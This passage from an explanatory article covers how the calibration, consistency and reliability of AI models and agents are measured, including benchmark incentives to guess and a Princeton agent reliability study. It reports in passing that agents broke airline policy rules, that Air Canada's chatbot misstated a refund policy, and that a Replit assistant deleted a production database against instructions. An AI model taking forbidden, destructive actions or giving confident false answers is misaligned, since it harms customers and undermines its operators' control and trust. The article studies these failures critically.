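| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
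| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.005 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Error rate if the airline accepts only half the decisions, those with the highest confidence | 20% | 0% |

The two models are about equally well calibrated, but only F's confidence helps the airline decide which claims to check.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

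ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

For F, the ECE is 0.5 × |1 − 0.99| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.005. E's perfect score shows that a low ECE can be useless in practice. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. If half the answers in a bin have 81% confidence and are right 89% of the time, and the other half have 89% confidence and are right 81% of the time, the two errors cancel and the bin looks perfectly calibrated.

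The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between the confidence *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = average of (*p* − *y*)²

E's score is 0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is *q*, the expected score is

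*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and the second is smallest, at zero, when *p* = *q*. The squaring matters because with the plain distance |*p* − *y*|, a model with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% but only 0.40 for stating 100%.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They also give a way to split the Brier score into three parts:

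Brier = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy, and is zero for E. F's accuracy is 20 points above average on half the claims and 20 points below on the rest, so its resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Miscalibration is almost zero for both models.

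*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. For F, 500 of the 800 right answers have higher confidence than every wrong answer and the other 300 tie with every wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.625 + 0.375/2 ≈ 0.81. A model whose confidence carries no information about whether its answers are right scores 0.5.

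A *risk–coverage curve* shows what happens if a system declines to answer whenever its confidence is below some threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it still answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 50% raises F's coverage from 50% to 100% and its risk from zero to 20%. E either answers everything, with a risk of 20%, or declines everything.

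The right threshold depends on costs. If a wrong decision costs $20 and passing a claim to staff, who always decide correctly, costs $5, then acting at confidence *p* has an expected loss of $20 × (1 − *p*), which exceeds $5 when *p* is below 75%. With E, the airline acts on every claim and loses 200 × $20 = $4,000. With F, it passes on the 500 doubtful claims and spends $2,500. But if F had given those claims a confidence of 80% instead of 60%, the airline would have acted on them all and lost $4,000. F's AUROC would have stayed the same, while its ECE would have risen to 0.105. An operator therefore needs both discrimination, to separate the doubtful cases, and calibration, to know where to set the threshold.

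### Overconfident networks

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes/no tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this was no longer true of the larger, more accurate networks then in use. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a five-layer design from the 1990s.

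Guo and colleagues suggest that this overconfidence comes from training, which rewards a network for putting a high probability on the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. On new images it is right less often, but its confidence stays high. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. Guo and colleagues don't claim to have proved the cause, but larger networks and weaker penalties on large weights were both associated with worse calibration.

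They also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling. A classifier produces a raw score *z* for each category and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, *T*, before the conversion:

probability of category *k* = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / sum over categories *j* of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

With two categories and raw scores of 4 and 0, the confidence is 98% at *T* = 1 and 88% at *T* = 2. Developers choose the *T* that best fits a set of held-out examples. Adjusting this one number reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It never changes which category has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. With two categories, it also preserves the order of the confidences, so it can't improve AUROC. Temperature scaling could correct an overconfident version of F but could not turn E into F.

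The method assumes that the held-out examples resemble the inputs the network will meet in use. Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by distorting images in 16 ways, at five levels of intensity. Every method they compared became less well calibrated as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on mildly distorted images, but its ECE rose significantly on heavily distorted ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks was the most robust method, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with more capacity did no better than the ordinary one.

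Most methods still gave high confidence on inputs that belonged to none of the known categories, where no answer could be right. In one test, networks trained on handwritten digits had to classify images from a different dataset, Not-MNIST. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) confirmed the general pattern in newer image models. Most were slightly overconfident on familiar data and became more overconfident as the data differed more from what they were trained on.

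The refund model that relied on attachments shows why this happens. On past claims, its 95% confidence was perfectly calibrated. With the new form, the model used the same clue as before, so its confidence stayed at 95% although its accuracy had fallen to 50%. Its ECE would rise from zero to 0.45.

### A guarantee that depends on familiar inputs

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set will contain the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one.

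The airline takes 99 past claims that the model did not train on. It scores each claim as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right decision, so a high score means the model thought the right decision was unlikely. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as a cut-off. For a new claim, the airline keeps every possible decision whose score would not exceed the cut-off. The agent can act if only "approve" remains, but a person decides if both "approve" and "deny" remain.

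If the new claim comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the score of its right decision is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that the score is among the lowest 90 and the set includes the right decision. In general, with *n* past cases and an acceptable miss rate of α, the cut-off is the score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

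The guarantee is an average over all claims. If nine tenths of customers type their claims and the rest dictate them, the sets could contain the right decision for 95% of typed claims but only 45% of dictated ones and still meet the 90% target.

The guarantee also stops holding when the data shift, because the new score is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. The attachment model was 95% confident and 95% accurate, so about 94 of the 99 past scores are 0.05 and the rest are 0.95. The cut-off is therefore 0.05, and every set contains only the model's preferred decision. After the new form is introduced, that decision is right 50% of the time instead of the promised 90%. Every set still contains exactly one decision, so the airline can't detect the drop in accuracy from the output.

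Statisticians can sometimes restore the guarantee by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. But that requires knowing how the mix of inputs has changed, and it assumes that the right answer for a given input has stayed the same. It wouldn't work for the attachment model, because an attachment no longer means what it used to.

### Asking language models how sure they are

Users of commercial language models often can't see the models' internal probabilities, but they can ask a model to state its confidence in words or numbers. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions are private, so the models can't have trained on them. They fall into four groups of 50: picturing a physical scene, precise arithmetic, recalling a specific word from a well-known book, and facts that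 nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

The table compares five of the models with a volunteer who answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question. The last column gives the Brier score each would have had if it had always stated its own average accuracy as its confidence, as Model E does.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
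|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top three scores are too close to rank, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from accuracy and the volunteer gained more from knowing which answers were doubtful. The volunteer's score was 0.103 better than it would have been with the same confidence on every answer, a larger improvement than any of the 15 models achieved. There was only one volunteer, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

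By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no more useful than stating 69% every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better if it had stated the same confidence every time. It almost always gave a confidence near 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident about physical scenes and remembered words.

On the unknowable questions, the better models mostly gave 25% as their confidence, which is right for a blind guess among four options, but they answered correctly more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence. Another possibility is that some of the wrong options were easy to rule out, although the volunteer got only 28% of these questions right.

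*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard sets, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and generally underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people, known as the hard–easy effect.

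The effect arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. To measure this, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, in which the model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then gives the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables provide the true probability for any guess, so the researchers could vary the difficulty while keeping the question the same. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for a one-year margin, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a 20-year margin, where the true chance was 92.0%.

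A model's overconfidence therefore depends on how hard the questions are. Easier questions would have produced less of it, or even underconfidence, so a single ECE is a poor guide to how a model will do on harder work.

The five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six others. Their overconfidence grew by about 1.7 points for every 10 points of added difficulty, compared with 7.3 for the others. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty and averaged 80%, while its true chance of success was 53%. In *Confidence Bench*, GPT-5 also had a worse Brier score at low reasoning effort (0.141) than at standard effort (0.117), though high effort brought no further gain (0.121). The reasoning models in LifeEval were also generally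 larger and newer, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

### What the stated number leaves out

A model's internal activity can contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in three small open-weight models. They had a model answer each question 50 times to measure how often it was right, then trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict this success rate from the model's internal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured success rate at 0.80, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

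A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the model's activity, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adjusting the activity so that the stated confidence matched the first probe's estimate improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information but fail to express it. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. They trained the first probe on a record of which questions the model had answered correctly, and the model itself doesn't have that record. The probe also reads the model's activity at the end of the question, before the model answers, so it can detect that the model often gets that kind of question wrong, but not that a particular answer contains a slip.

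Training can bring out some of this information. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model with 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer given with confidence *p*, and with −*p*² for a wrong one. This is a point for being right minus the Brier penalty, so the model earns the most on average when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. On factual questions, accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of the model's errors that were strongly overconfident fell from 89% to 4%. The model's internal activity suggested that training had sharpened a signal that was already there.

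The same kind of reward doesn't always improve discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, including the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning adjusts only what a model tries, so a model that almost never tries "20%" learns little about when 20% is right. After Qwen3-8B was trained with this kind of reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Giving the model examples across the whole range of confidence before this training improved both calibration and discrimination.

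A harder test is whether the improvement carries over to other subjects. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence twice. The first confidence, stated before any reasoning, is trained to match the share of several attempts at the question that succeed. The second, stated after the answer, is trained to match whether that answer is right. All the training questions were maths problems with numerical answers. The table compares the smaller of their two models, using the second confidence, with the same model trained only to answer correctly.

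| Test | Accuracy with *CALIBER* | ECE, trained only for correct answers | ECE with *CALIBER* | AUROC with *CALIBER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems like those in training | 78.0% | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.806 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 63.0% | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.809 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.2% | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.585 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 5.0% | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.669 |

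Calibration improved on every test, so some of what the model learned applied beyond maths. But its calibration error was three to ten times as large on unfamiliar subjects as on maths. The maths figure also slightly understates the error, because the researchers used the same maths questions to choose which version of the model to report. On GPQA, the model's confidence was fairly well calibrated overall but was little better than chance at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. On SimpleQA, giving every answer 5% confidence would have produced a better Brier score than the trained model's (0.048 against 0.163).

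The larger model did better on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.731, but worse on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.399. Another method that Finlay and colleagues tried on the larger model is a real example of Model E, with an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508 on the maths problems.

All of these training methods need somebody to mark the answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) avoids this by having the model answer each of many questions twice and recording whether the two answers agree. A predictor trained on these records then estimates, from a single answer, how likely the model is to repeat it. The method substantially improved calibration across nine models and five tasks, because models tend to repeat their right answers more than their wrong ones. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the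 prediction of agreement, and holds only if new questions resemble those used for training. If a model makes the same mistake every time, like System A on its ten impossible tasks, the method would assign high confidence to those wrong answers.

### How often do models answer when they should decline?

A model can also express doubt by not answering. The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in many fields and lets models decline. It reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

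hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions the model did not answer correctly

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. In 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Out of every 100 questions, each model failed to answer 61 correctly. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49 of those, and Grok 4 to about 39.

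A model that knows less can still have a lower hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly that it answers wrongly instead of declining. In *AA-Omniscience*, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B were less accurate than the leading models but had low hallucination rates because they mostly declined the questions they couldn't answer correctly. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. But a low rate doesn't by itself make a model safer to rely on. If one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 60%, it gives six wrong answers. If another answers 30 correctly and has a rate of 10%, it gives seven. When the first model answers, it is wrong 6% of the time, compared with 19% for the second.

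The rate also counts a wrong guess the same as a false fact the model learned from its training data, although the model had reason to decline to answer only when it was guessing.

### Does grading teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because the usual tests reward it. They start with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. They expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

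Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* for answering and zero for declining, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for declining.

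Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing the correct answer to each of the other 40. If one model guesses on those 40, it scores 70 on average, with 30 wrong answers. If the other leaves them blank, it gives no wrong answers but scores 60, so it would rank lower on a leaderboard.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

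*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The deduction is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With a deduction of 1 point, the guessing model in the example scores 70 − 30 = 40 and the other still scores 60. They want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate test of hallucination would count for little against many tests that reward guessing.

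The calculation is correct, but it describes what a test rewards, which shapes a model only if developers train or select models to do well on that test. Kalai and colleagues offer no experiment in which changing the benchmarks changed the models. *CALIBER* gives some indirect support. Training the smaller model only for correct answers lowered the AUROC of its stated confidence on maths from 0.644 to 0.502, which is no better than chance. This shows that stated confidence can become meaningless when the reward ignores it, but it does not show that the model learned to guess.

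Ordinary grading may encourage models to guess, but a developer can evidently resist that incentive. OpenAI and Anthropic compete on much the same benchmarks, yet in 2025 GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% while Claude 4.5 Haiku's was low.

It is also unclear whether a model should decline to answer when it is unsure. A best guess with an honest confidence of 30% is often more useful than "I don't know", and a test can score the answer and the confidence separately, as *Confidence Bench* does. Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories, and that their scheme treats trivial and dangerous errors alike. They defend the scheme as a practical change to existing tests.

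A penalty for wrong answers also can't give a model information it lacks. If a model's confidence is barely related to whether it is right, as on GPQA in the *CALIBER* tests, a stricter penalty will make the model decline to answer more often, but it will withhold nearly the same share of its right answers as of its wrong ones.

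## Has reliability improved as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues measured confidence and the other parts of reliability in agents built on models from 2024 to 2026. They conclude that accuracy has risen steeply while reliability has improved only a little. Their data support a milder conclusion, that newer agents are clearly more reliable overall but their failure rate has fallen faster than their unreliability. Part of the apparent lack of progress comes from how reliability is scored.

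### How the study worked

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each model worked on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after faulty ones were removed, and on 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. GAIA questions have short factual answers, but finding them can require searching the web, doing calculations and reading attached files. People typically answer more than 90% of the questions correctly.

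The protocol specified five runs of every task under the same conditions, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. They gave the agent five paraphrases of each instruction, written by GPT-4o. They made tools and logins fail with a probability of 0.2. They also altered formats, for example by renaming tools or writing dates differently. When an agent finished a task, it rated its own confidence, and a language model searched the record of its actions for broken rules.

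*Outcome consistency* is the main measure of whether repeated runs agree. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs of a task, it scores

(2*p* − 1)²

on that task. With five runs, it gets 1 for five successes or none, 0.36 for four or one, and 0.04 for three or two. The evaluator then averages over tasks. System A, which always solves 90 tasks and never solves the other ten, scores 1. System B, with a 90% chance on every task, would score 0.8² = 0.64 in the long run.

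The consistency score averages this with two other measures: how similar the agent's actions are from run to run, and how much its costs and running time vary. *Robustness* is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that solves 60% of tasks normally and 54% when tools fail scores 0.9 for robustness to faults. *Predictability* is 1 minus the Brier score. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

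Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of that average because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. They treat any decline in safety as breaking a separate, hard limit.

### Overall results

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's dashboard, gives the final scores. The table shows four of the 15 models, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
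|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 46.7% | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

From the oldest model to the newest, accuracy rose by 63 percentage points and overall reliability by 0.16. About four fifths of the reliability gain came from predictability. Including safety in the average would have raised the gain only to 0.18.

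The 63-point gain in accuracy and the 0.16 gain in reliability can't be compared directly, because the useful part of the reliability scale starts well above zero. Claude 3 Haiku fails five tasks in six and still scores 0.69 for reliability, since an agent that fails the same tasks every time counts as consistent, and one that does equally badly when tools break counts as robust.

One way around this is to measure how much of the remaining shortfall each new model removed. An agent's shortfall in accuracy is its failure rate, or its distance from 100%, and its shortfall in reliability is its distance from a score of 1. The next table compares three pairs of models this way. The scores come from Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google and the dashboard's pages for OpenAI's models.

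| Older and newer model | Benchmark | Fall in failure rate | Fall in reliability shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 61% | 38% |
| | τ-bench | 53% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 50% | 21% |
| | τ-bench | 37% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 44% | 25% |
| | τ-bench | 48% | 40% |

Reliability lagged behind accuracy in all six comparisons, as Rabanser and colleagues concluded. But the lag is modest for two of the three pairs on τ-bench, and a model that removes 40% of its predecessor's shortfall has made more than a "small" improvement. Rabanser and colleagues also find larger gains on τ-bench than on GAIA, and suspect this is because the fixed procedures of customer service leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong.

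Princeton University describes GPT-5.5 as no more reliable than its predecessors on GAIA, although it scored 0.79 there, against 0.72 for GPT-5.2. The description may be based on a comparison with GPT-5.2 using more reasoning, which the study also tested.

### Consistency

Consistency has hardly improved by the study's measure. GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku both average 0.72, although GPT-5.5 solves more than four times as many tasks.

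On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, GPT-5.5 has an outcome consistency of 0.60. This corresponds to mixed results, right on some runs and wrong on others, for between 42% of the questions (if every split was three to two) and 63% (if every split was four to one). A user who gets a right answer to one of these questions can't count on getting it again. Gemini 3.5 Flash, another recent model, is more consistent. It scores 0.84, which corresponds to mixed results on 17% to 25% of the questions.

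Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.84 on GAIA as well, but it gets only 12.9% of the questions right, so its consistency comes mostly from failing the same questions repeatedly. The formula treats success and failure alike. An agent with a 10% or 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, while one with a 50% chance scores zero. As models improve from failing most tasks to solving most of them, their success rates on some tasks have to pass through the range near 50%, so consistency can fall for a while even though no user is worse off.

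The τ-bench results show how much this matters. The paper specifies five runs per task, but the dashboard's scores for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 fit three runs. Their accuracies are whole numbers of successes out of 78, which is 26 × 3, and none of them is possible with 130 runs. If there were three runs, the published accuracy and outcome consistency together nearly determine how many of the 26 tasks each agent solved every time:

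| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Tasks solved in every run | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks never solved | 16 to 18 | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

Outcome consistency rose by only 0.07, a difference of two tasks. But the number of tasks that a customer could rely on the agent to complete rose from at most three to at least 18. An airline would care much more about the second change. Outcome consistency measures only how often the result of a run depends on luck, which has improved little.

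Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more between runs. Part of the pattern could also arise because smaller models fail the same tasks on every run. That would not explain why their actions are consistent, though, because the researchers compared actions only across successful runs.

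In those comparisons, agents chose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.53 for consistency in their sequence. Some of this gap comes from how the measures are defined, because reordering the same actions lowers only the sequence score. A varying order can still be a nuisance for a company that has to audit what its agent did.

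Costs, running times and similar quantities also vary. GPT-5.5's score of 0.61 for resources on GAIA means that their standard deviation was about half their average, compared with about 17% of the average on τ-bench. For most models, costs became less predictable on GAIA's harder questions. The Gemini models and many of the Claude models took many more actions on those questions, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "try harder" strategy.

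### A corrected formula

The preprint of the Princeton study mistakenly used a harsher formula for outcome consistency. The formula divided the variance of the runs by *p*(1 − *p*), the largest variance possible at a success rate of *p*, and subtracted the result from 1. But the variance included the usual correction for small samples, which multiplies it by *K*/(*K* − 1) for *K* runs. With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 whenever the results were mixed. The score came to 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the program raised to zero, so an agent that succeeded in four of five runs got the same score as one that succeeded in two.

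Four readers independently spotted the error, and the final paper uses (2*p* − 1)². Consistency scores are much lower in the preprint because of the formula, not the agents.

The new formula slightly overestimates how consistent an agent will be in future runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success should score zero, but in five runs it will sometimes succeed four or five times by luck, so its average score will be 0.2. With three runs, the average is 0.33. Removing this bias would lower GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on τ-bench from 0.83 to 0.74. Princeton University defends the formula, arguing that the score should describe the runs that took place rather than estimate what would happen in others, but an airline deciding whether to deploy an agent needs that estimate.

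### Confidence

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and the Claude models do particularly well on both GAIA and τ-bench. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, has improved less steadily. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the AUROC on τ-bench rose from 0.57 to 0.72. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, it fell from 0.77 to 0.57 on GAIA and stayed close to chance on τ-bench.

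Some of the improvement in calibration is really an improvement in accuracy. Suppose an agent says it is 100% confident after every task. Its Brier score is then simply its failure rate, so its predictability equals its accuracy, and it will look better calibrated each time it gets more accurate. The Gemini Flash models come close to this on τ-bench:

| | Accuracy | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
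| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.82 |

GPT-5.5's confidence, by contrast, carried some information about individual answers. The model was right 62.8% of the time on GAIA, and its predictability was 0.80. It would have scored 0.63 if it had always stated complete confidence, and 0.77 if it had always stated 63%.

The agents also gave their ratings only after finishing. A low rating can send a case to a person for review, but by then a refund agent may have already paid the refund.

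Rabanser and colleagues use Air Canada's chatbot to show why reliability matters. The chatbot told a customer that the airline would refund part of a full-price ticket to a family funeral if the customer applied within 90 days. The airline's policy ruled out such refunds after travel, and a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues argue that measuring the chatbot's calibration would have exposed the problem. That is plausible, but they have no record of how confident the chatbot was, and a test would have caught this error only if it had included questions about that policy or similar ones.

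### Broken tools and reworded requests

When tools failed, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, averaged over the two benchmarks. GPT-5.2 was the clearest exception, keeping only 62% on GAIA. Format changes also did little harm to most agents.

Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more. The 15 agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy, with an average of about 86%. The two tests may not be equally hard, however. An agent that fails to log in gets an error message, which shows that something is wrong and often what to do about it, but nothing signals that it has misread a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

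Faulty paraphrases probably aren't the main explanation, though GPT-4o might have dropped details that some tasks needed. The two agents with the highest reliability on GAIA have similar accuracy, 68.5% and 73.3%, but when the questions were reworded, one kept 77% of its accuracy and the other 96%. If the paraphrases had ruined many questions, both agents should have done noticeably worse. Newer models generally keep somewhat more of their accuracy on this test. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 90%, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

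Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and it had little room to rise. Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.98 for robustness on τ-bench in 2024. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they tested cover only some of those an agent would meet in use, and they call for benchmarks with more demanding ones. It is unclear from this test whether newer models would handle harder changes better than older ones or be just as fragile.

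### Severe violations

The airline tasks come with four rules: make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify the customer's identity, and resist attempts to get around the policy. Newer agents break these rules far less often. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs, GPT-5.2 in 5% and GPT-5.5 in 6%. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation across the models.

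Some of the remaining violations are serious. GPT-5.5's rate corresponds to five runs out of 78, with an average severity of 0.6. A medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1, so at least one of the five must have been of high severity. By the same reasoning, so must at least one of GPT-5.2's four.

These counts are much too small to show how often the failures that would most worry an airline occur. With five violations in 78 independent runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. Nearly all the safety evidence comes from the 26 airline tasks, because agents rarely broke a rule on GAIA. A language model judged the violations, so some severity ratings may be wrong. But severe failures do occur in use. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

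### Does greater capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues think reliability should be measured separately even in capable agents, unless the agents' accuracy is perfect. They expect agents to stay well short of perfect accuracy for the foreseeable future, partly because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

Their data give the objection more support than this reply suggests. Across the 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, so an agent's accuracy predicts its reliability score fairly well. The correlation is strongest for predictability, at 0.93, though this is partly a result of the formula, as the Gemini Flash models show. It is only about 0.54 for consistency.

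Other studies give better evidence for measuring reliability separately from accuracy. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had nearly equal mean success rates, but Kimi-K3 had mixed results on more than three times as many tasks. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference. The reinforcement learning that Milletarì and Kundu studied also seems to have improved reliability directly. METR estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete has grown at similar rates for 50% and 80% success, which is hard to reconcile with a general lag in reliability.

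Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Besides the brainstorming tool mentioned earlier, Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets around an obstacle by varying its approach, when a more rigid agent would be stopped. Training an agent to be consistent could also discourage it from exploring and learning new strategies. They reply that users can leave out any measure that doesn't suit their purpose.

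Consistency still shows no clear upward trend if we leave out the similarity of actions, its most debatable measure. The average of outcome and resource consistency is 0.75 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.72 for GPT-5.5 and 0.80 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Whether that matters depends on who acts on the output. A programmer who reviews every suggestion from a coding assistant can tolerate inconsistency, which helps explain why these assistants spread before they were reliable. An agent that issues refunds by itself has no reviewer, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required level of reliability should rise with an agent's autonomy.

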